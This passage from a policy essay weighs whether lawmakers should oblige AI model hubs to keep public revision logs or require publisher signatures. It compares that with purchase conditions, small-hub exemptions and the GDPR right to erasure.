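The best argument for a legal duty is that the hub pays for the log while others benefit from it. If an intruder replaces a model, for example, the hospital that runs it suffers the harm. Voluntary signing also has a poor record, as PyPI's PGP signatures showed. But Maven Central got almost every publisher to sign by requiring it, so signing can be compulsory without legislation.

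A law could also require the wrong thing. If lawmakers only told hubs to sign every model, the easiest way to comply would be to use one company key and no public log, the design that did worst against an intruder inside the hub. A law written ten years ago might have required PGP. It would be better to require a result, such as outsiders being able to detect a replaced file, and let hubs choose the method. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to be technology-neutral in this way.

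For a small hub, storage would cost almost nothing because log entries are short. The main expense would be staff time to answer erasure requests, investigate false alarms and repair the log when it fails. A university or volunteer group might close its hub rather than take on this work. Lawmakers could exempt small organisations, as the Digital Services Act does for many platform duties, or let them use a shared log run by someone else.

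Individual uploaders would hardly notice a duty that applied only to hubs. Requiring publishers to sign their uploads would be a bigger burden, because every hobbyist would have to look after a key or an outside account.

A condition of purchase avoids much of this. The European Union restricts the extra security requirements that member states can place on products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but any organisation may set stricter ones for what it buys or uses. Rules on use matter because most models on a hub are free. A health ministry could require its hospitals to run only models with a valid publisher signature, checked against an identity obtained outside the hub. A separate EU law on network security also lets governments set stricter rules for the technology that essential services use. NCSC-NZ and its partners already advise organisations to put security requirements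 in their contracts with AI suppliers.

Such conditions would work best on large publishers, which want government and business customers and can afford to sign. They would do little for a student who downloads a model at home, and a buyer's contract with a publisher doesn't oblige the hub to keep a log. Only the hub can record every change as it happens, so a legal duty makes more sense for logging than for signing. If the largest hubs don't start logs voluntarily, lawmakers could require them to publish the hash of every public revision, without names. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data it must keep by law, so a duty to log names would largely take away Lena's right to have hers removed.
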